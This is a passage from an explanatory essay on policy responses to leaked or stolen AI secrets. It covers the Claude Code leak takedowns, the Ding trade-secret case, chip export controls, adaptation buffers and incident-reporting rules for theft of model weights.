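Bostrom suggests a third option, slowing down the research that produces dangerous secrets. If a country can't keep its weapons research more than about one generation ahead of its rivals, faster research won't extend its lead for long and will give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The same could be true of AI companies if their insights leak or competitors rediscover them within months. But a company that slows down alone may let a rival make the discovery first, and the rival might publish it.

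Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share. They note that many insights improve AI systems in general, so the same technique may help with both medicine and weapons. A company can't separate the benefits of publishing such an insight from the risks by editing the paper. With a working exploit, it can publish the patch and a description of the flaw while withholding the exploit code.

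## What limits the harm once copies are beyond recall?

Someone who finds a software flaw can withhold the exploit code only until it is stolen. After that, as with stolen model weights or leaked facial data, people have to limit the damage while copies circulate. Courts can punish those who use the copies, governments can restrict access to the computers needed to run a stolen model, and likely victims can prepare.

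### Takedown notices and the Claude Code leak

A copyright owner who finds a leaked file on an American website can send the site a *takedown notice* under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). No judge has to approve the notice, and the site avoids liability by removing the file promptly. According to the *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* from GitHub, a code-sharing site, the procedure covers only copyrighted material, which generally excludes facts and data. The user who posted the file can also send a counter notice. GitHub then restores the file within 10 to 14 days unless the owner has gone to court.

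Anthropic used this procedure after it accidentally released Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a file in a new release pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the archive on 31 March, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error and said the archive contained no customer data or credentials, so it had nothing to rotate.

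The takedown temporarily disabled about 8,100 repositories (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). Many were legitimate *forks*, or personal copies, of a Claude Code repository that Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the original number, which allowed the others to return. A single notice often covers many copies, so one mistake can affect many people. In 2025, GitHub handled 2,661 notices that affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each.

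By then the developer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language. The rewrite, Claw-Code, gained about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online a month after the leak. Copyright protects the way someone writes a program but not the idea of how it works, so a rewrite can be lawful. Jenkins suspects that Claw-Code is too close to the original, but no court has compared them. Anthropic's copyright claim may also be weak, because Claude reportedly wrote around 90% of Claude Code, and US copyright requires a human author.

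The files also showed dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. Competitors who read about those features can plan around them, whatever happens to the files.

Meta sent takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA weights, but it is similarly unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers that a training program computed.

### Trade secrets and the Ding case

*Trade-secret law* protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It covers know-how as well as files, so it suits algorithmic insights better than copyright does. The owner can claim damages or ask a court to forbid a company from using the secret. A company is liable if it knew or should have known that the information was stolen, but not if it made the same discovery itself.

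This protection is weakest after a public leak, because information that everyone can find is no longer secret. The owner can still sue the leaker, but a claim against a stranger who downloads the file a year later is much harder to win.

Someone who steals trade secrets can also go to prison. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, and prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and some were chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

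In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, rather than Chinese companies.

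Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

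Less than a year in prison may not do much to deter an engineer who hopes to own part of a successful AI company, although the conviction will also make it hard to find another job. Police could arrest Ding because he was still in the United States. If he had moved to China first, he probably would not have been tried, since the two countries have no extradition treaty.

The US government can still put pressure on companies abroad. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five of them, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded, and another was MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had bought a stake in it. The other three have links to MiraclePlus. The sanctions block the companies' property and ban almost all dealings with them except importing goods,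 according to OFAC's official listing, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The sanctions can't get Google's files back, but they may make other investors more careful about what a new founder brings from a previous job.

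### Biometric privacy laws

Victims of a biometric leak usually can't identify the thief, so they sue the company that held the data. The best-known biometric privacy law in the United States, passed by Illinois in 2008, requires a company to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan. The company must store the data with reasonable care and delete it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

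People can sue for $1,000 over a careless violation and $5,000 over a reckless or deliberate one. An employer that carelessly stored the fingerprints of 5,000 workers could therefore owe $5 million. This gives companies a good reason to delete old fingerprints before they can leak. Victims of a breach may get money, but that doesn't undo the leak. The law excludes photographs, so a leak of licence pictures alone might not count, though courts have applied the law to templates made from photographs.

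Such a law can also limit what a lawful business does with face data it already has. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web and charged customers to search them by face. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under the Illinois law by agreeing not to offer its database to most private companies in the United States. Clearview kept the database, but far fewer people can use it.

The law works best against the holders least likely to do serious harm. Lawful companies have customers, bank accounts and offices, so they have a lot to lose by using stolen material. The threat of a lawsuit is probably enough to keep a stolen model out of large cloud companies' products, especially if a model fingerprint can show where it came from, and this reduces the number of people who can easily use it. But criminals who hide their identities are already breaking the law, and a foreign intelligence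 service has little to fear from an American court.

### How many chips does a stolen model need?

A government that can't identify the holder of a stolen model might still control the equipment needed to run it. Large models normally run on *accelerators*, chips designed for AI calculations. The whole model has to fit into the chips' memory, along with some working space.

A model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 0.5 terabytes at half a byte. The table includes an extra fifth for working space and is based on the assumption that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for $2 an hour.

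| | Two bytes per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one copy | 2.4 terabytes | 0.6 terabytes |
| Chips for one copy | 30 | 8 |
| Rent for one copy | $1,440 a day | $384 a day |
| Memory for 1,000 copies | 2,400 terabytes | 600 terabytes |
| Chips for 1,000 copies | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Rent for 1,000 copies | $1.44 million a day | $384,000 a day |

Eight chips fit in one standard server. Some large models also run slowly on an ordinary server with enough memory, so a thief who accepts slower output could manage with even less hardware. One copy can handle many requests at once, so a criminal group may need only one.

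A thousand copies are more useful to a company or government that wants the stolen model to do research or search thousands of networks for flaws. Few organisations own the 8,000 accelerators needed to run them, and a customer who rented that many would be hard to overlook. Control over chips can therefore limit how widely a thief uses a model, but it probably can't prevent all use.

### Export controls and customer checks

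The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began to judge applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five would be enough for one compressed copy of the model in the table.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls export controls on chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) useless against someone "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement". She thinks the controls are a much more realistic way to limit how many countries and companies can build the enormous clusters that train the best models. By the same reasoning, they could slow a state that wanted to run thousands of copies of a stolen model.

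A thief can also rent chips from a cloud company, and US export rules mostly cover selling chips, not renting them out. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Two years later it had not finalised the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department control remote access to chips, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

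Even a finished rule would have gaps. Someone who steals weights doesn't need to train a model, so reports on large training runs wouldn't cover them. Identity checks don't help much when criminals use somebody else's cloud account, since the provider has already verified the real owner. The provider could search its servers for known stolen files, but compression or further training changes the files so they no longer match the originals. Confidential computing, which hides a model from intruders, can also hide a stolen model from the provider.

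All these controls weaken as AI gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

Suppose the number of chips needed for a given amount of AI work fell tenfold every two years. The stolen model's file wouldn't shrink, but newer chips would do more work and smaller models would match it. Work that takes 8,000 chips today would take 800 in two years and 80 in four. If cloud companies had to investigate only customers who rented more than 1,000 chips, the rule would stop working within two years. Lowering the limit to 50 would keep it working a little longer, but companies would then have to investigate a great many universities and small businesses.

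Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with a few large plants but eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that real controls on nuclear weapons required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Officials can count chips too, but there is no fixed minimum number needed to run a dangerous model.

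*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that whether adversaries can get computing power matters less than whether companies can protect their deployed systems against misuse. But when a developer improves the safeguards on its own service, a stolen copy is unaffected, so the thief's possible victims have to improve their own protection.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

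Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps that lead to harm from AI. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available to other people, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Export controls and developers' safeguards act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act on the other three *adaptation*, and give model theft as one reason society needs them.

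*Avoidance* reduces the number of dangerous attempts, *defence* makes fewer of them succeed, and *remedy* reduces the damage from those that do. The first two examples below come from the paper, and the third applies the same scheme to licence scans like those stolen from IDScan.

| | Fake emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | Cyberattack on power and hospitals | Fraud with a stolen licence scan |
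|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Help other countries prosecute attackers | Shut down markets that sell scans |
| Defence | Train staff to recognise fake emails | Find and patch flaws; share warnings | Ask applicants for a second proof of identity |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones | Have backup power and rehearse repairs | Cancel the loan and correct the victim's credit record |

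The false documents limit the harm from an irreversible leak more directly than most defenses do, because a thief who can't tell real weapon designs from fake ones gets less value from both. But the company has to plant them before the theft, and its own engineers have to be able to tell which designs are real.

Modest improvements at each step add up because their effects multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The yearly harm is then

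1,000 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $5 million

If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the harm falls to 500 × 0.05 × $25,000 = $625,000, an eighth of what it was. The thief still has the same copy, but its daily misuse value has fallen.

Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they work. Adaptation can take decades, as it did with smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI is changing much faster than cigarettes did.

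### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the best models and its arrival in widely available ones. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She argues that governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to keep the ability from everyone indefinitely.

Toner was replying to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She accepts all three as part of a broader plan but objects to relying on them for longer than a couple of years, since by then too many people could build or run a model with the same ability. She does favour lengthening the buffer before that happens, by having developers delay the free release of a new ability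 and researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier.

A thief who keeps stolen weights private can attack immediately, so that thief's victims get no buffer. Everyone else still has the time it takes a free model to catch up, which recent estimates put at three to seven months. If the thief posts the weights online, the buffer ends for everyone that day. It is therefore worth trying to discourage publication even after a theft.

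Three months may be enough to patch a popular web browser, but it is much too short for a water company that has to replace old control equipment. Toner admits that a buffer may be too short or the preparations too difficult, and that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She still thinks preparation is the better focus, because any given ability keeps getting cheaper and restrictions on it would become more invasive and less effective.

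### Who will do the preparing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, to study how society adapts to AI. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

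Slow adoption of AI gives society more time if attackers are slow to adopt it too. A large criminal business may have to reorganise before it can use a new model well, but three hackers with a stolen copy could start the same week. Hospitals and power companies often have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with this experience will be cautious about the next AI tool, including one that would protect it from hackers.

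Money is another obstacle to preparation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organisations that pay for preparation get only a small part of the benefit, so they do too little of it. For example, a hospital might spend $1 million on security that saves it $400,000 and saves its patients and neighbouring hospitals $3 million. The spending is worthwhile for society but not for the hospital, so somebody else has to pay for it or require it.

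Mengesha also finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. He suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree on procedures in advance and have a permanent place to coordinate. With similar preparation, power companies could already know whom to call and which systems to disconnect first after a theft of weights.

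### What if the attacker has the advantage for years?

Biological attacks are harder to prepare for than attacks on software. Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine about eleven months later, and most people waited longer to get one. If a stolen model helped someone create a dangerous virus, defenders might need years to develop a defense, and a single attack could kill a great many people. Supporters of strict controls conclude that the only safe course is to keep such a model from spreading.

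Toner replies that many biological defences don't depend on knowing which disease is coming. Before any theft, governments can stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks, and pay for antivirals and vaccines that work against many viruses.

An attacker who has the model also needs laboratory materials and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request and refuse dangerous ones. But as with Social Security numbers, the attacker needs only one business that doesn't check properly.

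These replies show that preparation would reduce the harm, but they don't show that it would reduce it enough. Toner says she isn't an expert on biosecurity and offers her list only as a sketch. Until the stockpiles and checks exist, the case for secrecy and tight security is stronger for dangerous biology than for most hacking skills, where a patch can follow within weeks. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

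### Finding out about the theft

Detecting a theft earlier helps defenders more than shortening the deadline for reporting it. Suppose a thief copies a model on its release day, and an equally capable free model appears 93 days later. If the developer notices the theft on day 60 and has 15 days to report it, the authorities may not hear until day 75, which leaves them 18 days to act. A three-day deadline would leave them 30. If the developer notices on day 10 instead, they have 68 days even with the 15-day deadline. In the SolarWinds case, the intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months, far longer than the 93 days in this example.

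A developer that discovers a theft can tell the authorities what the model does well and let likely targets use the model to look for their own weaknesses. It may be reluctant to do either, because news of the theft could bring lawsuits and frighten investors. Bernardi and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments require companies to report AI incidents and protect whistleblowers. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted reporting rules.

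| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", including theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
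| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Normally 5 days |

California's definition leaves a large gap. If a foreign government copied a leading model's weights, the theft wouldn't trigger the part of the law that mentions weights until somebody died or was injured, and by then most of the buffer might be gone. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a broader version of the RAISE Act, which covered any theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then had the bill rewritten to follow California's law more closely.

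The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death or the disruption of essential services, so it is unclear whether a theft without known victims would count. The code of practice is more useful because it explicitly lists the theft of weights. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused.

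European privacy law could add a shorter deadline. If the stolen weights contain memorized personal data, regulators may treat the theft as a personal data breach, which companies normally have to report within 72 hours.

The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

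All of these reports go to officials. California's emergency services office can pass them on to other parts of government, but from 2027 it will publish only an annual summary without company names. A hospital or power company would need a direct warning from the developer or the government to start preparing in time.
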